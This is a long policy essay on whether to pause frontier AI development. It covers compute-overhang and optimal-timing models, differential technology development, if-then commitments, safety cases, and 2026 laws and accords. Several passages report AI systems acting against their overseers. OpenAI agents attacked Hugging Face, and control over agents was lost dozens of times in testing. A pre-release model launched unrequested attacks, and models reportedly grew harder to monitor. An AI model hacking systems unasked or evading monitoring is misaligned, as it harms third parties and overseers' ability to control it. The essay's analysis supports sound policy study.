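Gan's equations show roughly how large the jump could be. In his scenario, compute doubles every six months, and AI takes 18 months to go from being able to fully automate software engineering to surpassing top human experts. The table shows what happens if companies pause at the start of those 18 months and then resume with the same share of their chips as before.

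| Length of the pause | Compute at restart | Time from restart to completion | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 18.0 months | None |
| 6 months | 2× | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 4× | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 16× | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 64× | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so the time to completion falls more slowly than compute grows. Under this assumption, a one-year pause delays completion by only about five months, and after a three-year pause the whole dangerous period takes less than four months.

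The table probably overstates the jump, at least for long pauses. Compute has grown quickly mainly because companies have bought far more chips, and they might buy fewer if they could not use them to train better models. Belrose's estimate counted only improvements in the chips themselves. Performance for a given price had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would improve by only a third in one year, slightly more than double in three, and be 16 times better after ten years and 256 times better after twenty. Customers would still need chips to run existing models during a pause, so the true jump would probably lie between the two estimates.

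A jump would not necessarily be harmful. In Gan's model, a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything, provided that compute keeps growing. The initial AI system is not very dangerous, so spending an extra year with it adds only 0.03 to the total hazard. Companies then move through the later, more dangerous stages faster, which reduces the total hazard by 0.20.

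That result depends on the assumption that an advance is equally dangerous at any speed. Belrose, by contrast, expected most of the risk from misaligned AI to come from sudden jumps, because people would have little time to notice a fault in one model before building the next, and could not use well-tested models to check slightly better ones. Gan acknowledges that a jump could raise the risk if doubling the speed of progress more than doubles the danger. Belrose's assumption seems more realistic when people have to find and fix the faults, since having more chips does not make people work faster. An overhang might do less harm if AI systems did most of the checking.

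More chips can also make existing models more capable during a pause. A model often gives better answers if it can try many approaches and compare them, and better hardware makes this cheaper. Companies could also run many more copies of each model. In Gan's equation, state hazard depends only on capability, so the equation leaves out the effect of additional chips and may understate the danger of waiting without a cap on them.

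A cap that held total compute steady would remove the hardware overhang. Development would still take 18 months after a one-year pause, so it would finish a full year later. People would also lose the doubtful benefit of racing through the dangerous stages, so the only benefit of the pause would be what they learned from it. Gan kept compute fixed during the pause when he fitted his 40% figure. A cap on chips alone would still allow an overhang of better methods. The MIRI draft would limit both chips and research, and supporters of that approach can fairly answer that an overhang results from an incomplete pause.

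Governments could instead let the chips accumulate but limit their use after the pause. After a year, a company in Gan's scenario could match its original rate of progress with an eighth of its compute rather than half, leaving the rest for safety work and customers. The overhang would then make development safer. But inspectors would have to distinguish capability research from safety research in the same data centre, when companies have the most to gain from passing one off as the other.

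### What people lose by waiting

A pause that lowers the risk of catastrophe also delays the benefits of better AI. Gan estimates how much customers would lose under a plan that greatly lowers the risk, in which a company uses all its compute for safety research for a year, then repeats its original development path while still using every spare chip for safety. Even if safety research is only 69% as productive as he otherwise assumes, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers would lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two and a half. If safety research were as productive as he assumes, a milder plan would leave the same risk, and customers would lose about 4%.

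Bostrom is more concerned with the people who would die during a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. On that assumption, delaying it by six weeks would lead to about seven million more deaths. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, rather than to Russian roulette, the common comparison. The patient may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation.

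His paper asks what would be best for people who are alive now. In its simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, people would face only the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and could expect to live another 1,400 years. Building it immediately lengthens the average life if

(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

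These figures compare building superintelligence now with never building it. Most supporters of a pause would rather build it later, so Bostrom also considers a delay during which safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. His formula for the best date amounts to a rule that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

(d − n) / (d + r),

where d is the annual death rate before superintelligence (2.5%), n is the rate afterwards (0.07%), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 1% a year, they should go ahead when the chance of killing everyone is 69%. If it falls by 10% a year, they should wait until it is 19%, and if it halves every year, until it is about 3%. Faster progress makes people more demanding because waiting gains them more.

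Bostrom then varies what people value. In the discounting column, they value each future year 3% less than the year before. The next column adds the assumption that life is twice as good after superintelligence, and the last adds that extra years matter less to someone who already has many.

| Initial risk | Annual fall in risk | Basic model | With discounting | And a better life | And less value in extra years |
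|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 4 days |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No delay | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 80% | 50% | 4.6 years | 4.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.2 years |

Most of the delays are shorter than supporters of a lasting ban would want, but few are zero. At an initial risk of 80%, the recommended delay lasts years in every version. The paper gives more support to a pause of a few years than a reader might expect from its 97% figure alone.

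Bostrom's formula and Gan's equation can give different answers for the same rate of learning. If S grows by 0.0086 a month, the risk falls by about 10% a year. At that rate, the one-year pause in the earlier example did slight harm, but in Bostrom's basic model the best delay is more than nine years if the initial risk is 50%. The answers differ because existing AI poses no danger in his basic model, so only ordinary deaths count against waiting. Bostrom also considers the possibility that advanced AI will make the world more dangerous before superintelligence arrives, for example by helping people make biological weapons. This shortens the best delay.

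### Doubts about Bostrom's numbers

Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for short delays. He gets it by assuming that people with an average of 40 years left are equally likely to die in any year, but most of those deaths will come late in the 40 years. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. With that rate in his formula, an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year justifies a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. The delay would be somewhat shorter if the formula accounted for the death rate rising as today's population ages, but still many times longer than eight months.

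In the model, the death rate also falls as soon as superintelligence arrives. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom notes that new treatments need long clinical trials and time to reach people worldwide, though he is discussing AI just short of superintelligence. If superintelligence also took years to reduce deaths, a short pause would still postpone the benefits, but fewer of today's oldest and sickest people would have lived to receive them even without a pause.

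A greater weakness is that Bostrom does not estimate how likely people are to live much longer without superintelligence. He accepts that if people became confident that the effects of ageing would decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because they would be less likely to die in that time than they now are in ten years. A pause on frontier training would not stop biologists from working on ageing or from using existing AI to do it. The more of superintelligence's medical benefit they can get that way, the weaker his case for haste is.

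His adjustment for caution is also mild. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or end it immediately. But someone with 40 years left who valued extra years as the last column of the table assumes, and did not discount the future, would accept a 93% chance of immediate death for a 7% chance of living 1,400 more years, a gamble many people would surely refuse.

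Waiting would benefit some people and harm others. Bostrom expects people who are old or ill to prefer an earlier date for superintelligence because they have little time to wait, and people whose lives are hard to prefer one because they have less to lose. He therefore thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay. A healthy 20-year-old who can expect another 60 years has much more to gain from waiting until the risk is lower. A single global average doesn't show this conflict, and a decision about superintelligence would impose one group's preferred risk on the other.

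Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause could go wrong. For example, an early pause could make people unwilling to try again, or work could shift to less careful developers. Several of the 14 describe a pause that fails to stop the work, so they are reasons to design a pause well rather than to expect harm from a successful one. Others would apply even to a successful pause. People would live for longer with whatever dangers better AI could have reduced, and governments might use their enforcement powers to control people in other ways.

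### Counting future generations

The most important limit on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that Bostrom chose to consider only people who are alive now. In a note to the online version, he says he had planned to ask which date would minimise the risk to humanity's whole future, but left that question for work that "might never get done". He adds that anyone choosing a date would also have to consider other important factors. In what appears to be his own reply in the paper's online discussion, he says he would not claim that considering only living people is the correct moral standpoint or the one he holds overall.

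If future generations matter as much as people alive today, extinction is far worse than the deaths of eight billion people, because it also prevents all later generations from existing. A delay would harm future generations very little by comparison, since they would still enjoy the benefits of superintelligence once it arrived. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, from this point of view, even a very long delay in technology can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

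The delay would still have a limit, because other disasters could destroy civilisation in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background danger against the danger of superintelligence. To take invented numbers, suppose that other causes have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, that superintelligence would remove this danger, and that superintelligence itself starts with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year. If the only aim is for civilisation to survive, the best delay is 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's basic model. If the background danger is 1% a year, the best delay is about eight years.

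At the present death rate, 1.8 billion people would die during a 29-year delay. Someone who gives full weight to future generations might accept these deaths to reduce the risk of extinction from 20% to 1%, but someone who cares mainly about people alive today would probably not. Even if research settled how fast the risk falls, it could not resolve this disagreement.

Concern for the future doesn't always favour waiting. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few percent. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, so spreading safety techniques might not always make extinction less likely. According to Bostrom's summary, Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that faster economic growth could improve the odds of long-run survival even if it made the near future more dangerous, because richer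 societies spend more on safety and would get through the dangerous period sooner.

People who care about future generations also have a particular reason to fear a permanent pause, since every later generation would lose whatever a safe superintelligence could have given it. Each time the planned date for building superintelligence arrives, those in charge may postpone it again for the same reasons. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. It could happen even if everyone involved was consistent. If the people who decide are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, others with the same preference may have replaced them by the time those decades have passed.

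## Steering research and setting conditions on it instead of stopping it

Officials could set conditions for research and let work continue wherever developers meet them, instead of setting an end date for a pause that they might keep postponing. Most people who prefer planning to pausing favour something like this. Some want to direct money towards protective technologies, or to build institutions that can respond quickly to new dangers. Others want companies or governments to decide in advance which safeguards a model will need once it reaches a given capability.

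### Choosing what comes first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called the steering approach "differential technological development". It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) discussed it alongside the technological completion conjecture, which holds that every possible technology will eventually arrive if research continues. Even if that is true, people may still be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive. The order matters because, for example, a vaccine is far more useful before an epidemic than after it.

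Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into advice for policymakers in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They argued that efforts to make innovation responsible usually focus on one technology at a time and so overlook how one technology can reduce the risk from another. Safety technologies make the dangerous technology less harmful, defensive ones protect people from its effects, and substitutes do the same job with less risk, as wind power does when it replaces coal. In AI, a method for detecting deception in a model would be a safety technology, and software that repairs security holes before attackers find them would be a defensive one. A program that only predicts protein shapes might substitute for a general-purpose model in some laboratories.

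A research funder that followed Sandbrink and colleagues' principle would judge a proposal partly by its effect on other technologies. It would pay early for protective work that companies neglect, and hold back grants for dangerous work until the protection was ready. Governments could do the same through regulation and their own research budgets. Funders and governments would need to predict which technologies are dangerous and have some power over when they arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues thought both were sometimes possible, and that the effort could be worthwhile even after a harmful technology had spread. But because the principle includes delay, applying it in full to AI would mean pausing some research.

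The important thing is how long a danger exists before there is protection against it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a dangerous AI capability is 48 months away and a reliable defence against it is 60 months away, which leaves people exposed for 12 months. A project that brings the defence forward by six months and the danger by two shortens that gap to eight months. But one that brings the defence forward by three months and the danger by four lengthens it to 13, even if the researchers sincerely care about safety.

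Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside a neural network, partly to tell whether a model is hiding something, but their work has also helped other people design a more efficient model. In 2022 a team at Anthropic described "induction heads", small mechanisms in language models that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, published later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used tests based on this behaviour to find out why a faster kind of network was worse at language than the transformer, and then improved it.

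Richard Ren and colleagues found a related problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). They compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety tests, including a popular one for truthfulness, were strongly correlated with general ability. A company could therefore claim progress on safety just by training a bigger model. They recommended that safety researchers focus on properties that do not improve automatically as models become more capable.

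Funders can avoid much of the overlap between safety and capability research by paying for work that does little to advance capability, such as protecting model weights from thieves or preparing for engineered diseases. The overlap is hardest to avoid in alignment, where supporters of a pause think protection matters most. Outside funders also have limited leverage over frontier companies, which don't need grants.

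### Acting before the effects are clear

To steer research, people need to know early which technologies will be dangerous. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised people to prefer choices they can correct cheaply later.

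In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei used this dilemma to explain Anthropic's approach to regulation. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but not what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then could have imposed pointless duties and missed the worst dangers. He said Anthropic had seen this happen with its own safety rules. When it wrote a rigid list of requirements for future models, the ones that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. Revising rules is much harder for a legislature than for a company.

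Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. By June, Amodei thought the risks were definite enough to justify stricter rules. He proposed compulsory testing for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three) and giving the government power to block a model's release. The explanation is plausible, but it also suits Anthropic, which had mixed views on a stricter Californian bill in 2024.

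*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi, 2026), calls the same problem an "evidence dilemma". California responded by letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and having government bodies check it, so that later laws could be based on better information. Contributors to the report know the subject well, but they are also close to it, having since taken jobs at Anthropic, at OpenAI and in the state office that receives the companies' incident reports.

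Social scientists call this kind of preparation anticipatory governance. David Guston, who studied nanotechnology at Arizona State University, described it in 2014 as a capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". It involves studying several plausible futures rather than relying on one forecast, consulting the public, and bringing social scientists into laboratories while researchers are still making choices. For AI, governments would collect reports of incidents, decide in advance who may order a shutdown, and hire people who can test models.

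There is less time to steer AI research than there was with nanotechnology. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in the two years a legislature might spend on a bill. Meanwhile, the industry becomes harder to restrain. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

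Collingridge's dilemma is a problem for both sides of the debate about pausing. Pausing early leaves people knowing less about a technology's effects, while continuing gives more people a reason to resist change. Preparation works best if the first harms are small. OpenAI called its models' attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" and within weeks was asking for stricter rules, but a far more serious failure may come without a similar warning.

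### From a test to a release

In an if-then commitment, a developer decides now how to respond to evidence that will arrive later. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described the general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay releasing the model, or even developing it, until it does.

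Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had said that a model would need stricter safeguards if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. In one test, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Before the release, it added classifiers, which are smaller models that watch conversations and block help with such weapons, and more than 100 security measures to make the weights harder to steal.

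Each of these steps depended on Anthropic's judgement. Writing a plan for a weapon doesn't show that someone could build it, and a small trial can easily mislead. Anthropic also chose the threshold and decided for itself that the safeguards were good enough. But the commitment led it to put expensive protections in place before the release, without proof that they were necessary.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain have to write them. A rule requiring safety cases would be stricter than an if-then commitment, which usually lets a developer go ahead unless a test reveals a danger. Under the rule, the developer could not go ahead until it had shown that the danger was acceptably small.

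*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four arguments a developer could use to show that its model is safe. The developer could argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. After testing Opus 4, Anthropic could no longer be sure that the model was too weak to help with biological weapons, so it had to rely on its controls. Controls might not be enough for a model able to outwit its overseers, and nobody yet has a reliable way to show that such a model can be trusted. A regulator who insisted on a sound safety case might then have to refuse every application, which would amount to a pause.

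A less demanding regulator might accept paperwork that doesn't show a system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the document was full of errors and that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI company with a launch date has at least as strong a reason to assume its system is safe.

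### Whether companies have kept their word

Anthropic used to promise to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe in time. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its if-then commitments, and dropped that promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while rivals were racing ahead. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

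Kaplan's reason is the usual objection to a pause, applied to a conditional safeguard. The old promise may never have been believable, in which case Anthropic was only being more honest about what it would do. Yet nine months later it delayed a training run, though no known written commitment required it to. Its managers were evidently willing to accept some delay but wanted to decide when.

Similarly, the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

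Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for hacking. The company said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule this out, which was one of its reasons for pausing work that summer. *Path to Astra* confirmed the classification on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. The public got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers got its full abilities. The commitment therefore led to safeguards and a pause, but only 27 days passed between the warning and the start of the release.

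Outside tests of Astra continued after its release. According to The Next Web, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 28 September that a pre-release version, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, carried out an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. The public version has the filters, so these figures do not describe its everyday behaviour. But a safeguard designed to refuse dangerous requests may be less useful against a model that attacks without being asked.

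Independent studies have found uneven compliance with voluntary promises. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they had made to the Biden White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so some may have had better security than their scores suggest. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* in summer 2025 gave no company more than a C+ overall, or more than a D for its plans to keep superhuman systems under control. The Institute campaigns for a prohibition, so it is not a neutral judge, but it based its grades partly on the companies' own documents.

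It is often unclear whether a company has broken a commitment. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for models with that level of hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. While the framework was purely voluntary, OpenAI could interpret it however it liked, but by February 2026 a California law had made it risky for a company to misdescribe how well it was following its own rules.

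### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that they must all document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical or biological incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations.

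Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office can also evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, Meta did not, and X accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

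California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the law's requirements. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, follow and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report on each new frontier model before deploying it. Every three months, it must send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

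California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). One reason may be that the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the gap a mistake. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to have the ability to shut down a model in place before they began training it. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked the state in August 2026 to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It said it wanted companies to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

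New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's first version would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version does not include this ban. Illinois passed a law in mid-2026 that KPMG (2026) describes as based on the other two, with some additional requirements.

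The result is a patchwork in which governments know more about frontier models than they did but can rarely stop one.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who could stop a release | Who could stop a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The AI Office, within the EU | Nobody explicitly |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Nobody | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Nobody | Nobody |
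| Illinois's law | Passed | Nobody | Nobody |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Awaiting judgment | A judge, if the state wins | A judge, if the state wins |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | The company itself | The company itself |

Supporters of the state laws think compulsory disclosure is the right place to start. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) argues that it suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure is a good answer to the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, when regulators know too little about a technology's effects. But it does not help a government that learns a model is dangerous and has no power to act.

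Congress has not passed a comparable law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have created national duties for large frontier developers and, for three years, overridden state laws on model development (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The draft also required an independent third-party assessment, whereas the EU relies on companies' own declarations, according to George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. By November Trahan was reworking a later bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan might go ahead without him. The Democrats will control both houses from January.

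Amodei's November proposals would go further than any of the American laws. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

### What governments have enforced

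The AI Office made its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some concerned the security and outside evaluation of advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests marked the end of a cooperative grace period.

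In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging the EU to follow up such questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. The letter objected that the most demanding duties depend on what companies say about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. Without that capacity, the AI Office would have to rely largely on the companies' own safety reports.

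On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under older, more general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. The state argues that the danger to the public outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory faces the same problem and that the suit singled it out, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

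The suit asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once, each would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. OpenAI could lose more if a judge made it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. But the most important request is for an injunction, which could require OpenAI to change how it trains and tests its models. A court might impose conditions on training that no legislature has passed, but only after a harm had occurred and probably after a long case.

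### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee ensure that any problems are fixed.

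The Accord applies during training, which makes its scope wider than SB 53's in one useful respect. The companies promise that their models will "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An attack like the one on Hugging Face would clearly break that promise.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It names no common auditor or testing method, and sets no level of capability at which a company must add safeguards or stop. Companies are to work out shared standards in regular meetings. According to the text, it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. The Accord could help prepare for such a law, since companies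 that already employ auditors would have less reason to oppose one. But the poor record on the 2023 commitments to Biden is a reason not to rely on the Accord in the meantime.

### Why competition would spare safeguards but not a pause

If Vinge is right that competition would defeat a pause, it should also lead developers to drop expensive safeguards. Supporters of planning can reply that safeguards cost less than a pause, that they help even if some developers refuse them, and that laws can require them of every company in a market.

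The argument that conditions delay a company less than a pause would is strong for safeguards that take little time, such as publishing a safety plan or admitting an auditor. Some safeguards even bring in enough business to cover their cost, because customers do not want a model that breaks into other people's systems. But a small permanent slowdown adds up. If OpenAI extended its new monitoring, which has a 20% overhead in computing power, to all its research, the company would move about 9% more slowly, on Gan's assumption about compute and research speed. After 16 months it would have lost as much progress as in a six-week halt.

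Safeguards also become more expensive as models become more dangerous. Classifiers were enough for Anthropic to release Opus 4, but a model that might deceive its overseers could need months of study before anyone could responsibly use it. Customers will not pay much for protection against a disaster that would fall on everyone, so competition is most likely to remove the safeguards that matter most for long-run risk. Anthropic's policy change in February is evidence of this, since the company gave up the most expensive promise it had made.

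Safeguards can greatly reduce the total risk even if some developers refuse to adopt them. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of five developers independently has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that good safeguards cut this to 1%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 18.5% if no developer adopts the safeguards, 7.8% if four do, and 4.9% if all five do.

This reasoning fails if the developer who refuses is much more dangerous than the rest. If the fifth had a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would still be 18.3% after the other four adopted every safeguard. It would be higher still if the safeguards slowed the four and more of the work moved to the fifth. A partial pause can also help, as long as the offset rate is below 1. Safeguards are better than a partial pause mainly if they lower a developer's own risk without reducing its lead much.

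Laws deal with competition most directly, because a company has less to fear from complying if its rivals must comply too. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they are, so rules in California, New York and Illinois could affect the whole country. The EU can also regulate foreign companies that want European customers. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, an EU fine of 3% of revenue would be about $1.2 billion. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, which the same company takes in every 13 minutes, so a developer in a close race could decide to pay it rather than comply.

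Governments compete too. Rendall and colleagues warn that rivalry between the United States and China could lead to a race to the bottom on both regulation and safety practices, and they quote the Trump administration's aim to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. Trump signed an order in 2025 meant to block state laws on AI safety, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. When the EU announced a €890 million fine against Google under a different law, he accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay a very big price. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, nevertheless describes American states and foreign governments as converging on rules that make developers publish and follow safety frameworks. They have agreed most easily on the measures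 that cost companies least.

A law that can make every company in a market adopt costly safeguards could also make them all pause. The ability to bind rivals by law is therefore a reason to act through governments, but not a reason to prefer steering research to pausing it. Either kind of law would also miss some developers, because market rules work on those that want to sell something. The EU's strongest sanction, for example, is to keep a model away from European customers. A laboratory that trained models for its own government and sold nothing abroad would lose nothing by ignoring EU or Californian law.

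## Preparing the means to slow down later

Even if a law could make every company pause, someone would still have to decide when to use it. Some people want governments and companies to build the ability to slow down together, and to agree in advance on the signs that would make them use it. They prefer this to pausing today or relying on safeguards alone. Anthropic asked for such an option to pause in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July, and Dario Amodei linked to it in September when he used the same phrase for his own plan.

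People who disagree about whether AI is already dangerous can still agree to prepare for a later slowdown, because preparing doesn't require anyone to stop now. But the preparation has to be done before signs of danger appear. Suppose those signs appear nine months before a dangerous model does. If a legislature started drafting a law then and took two years to pass it, the law would come 15 months too late. If the law had already been passed and an agency needed only a month to invoke it, developers would stop eight months before the dangerous model was due.

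### Choosing the moment

In 2023 Scott Alexander distinguished a pause that starts at once from a "surgical" one that starts just before AI becomes dangerous. A later pause gives researchers more revealing models to study and lets a careful developer use its lead when safety work is most valuable. Amodei (2026) argues similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 "made little sense", because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious degree. He compares studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

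Gan's model gives less reason to wait, because an early pause lowers the risk almost as much as a later one, even if half of what researchers learn early becomes useless later. Waiting also leaves less room for error, since a surgical pause that starts a few months late may start after the danger has arrived.

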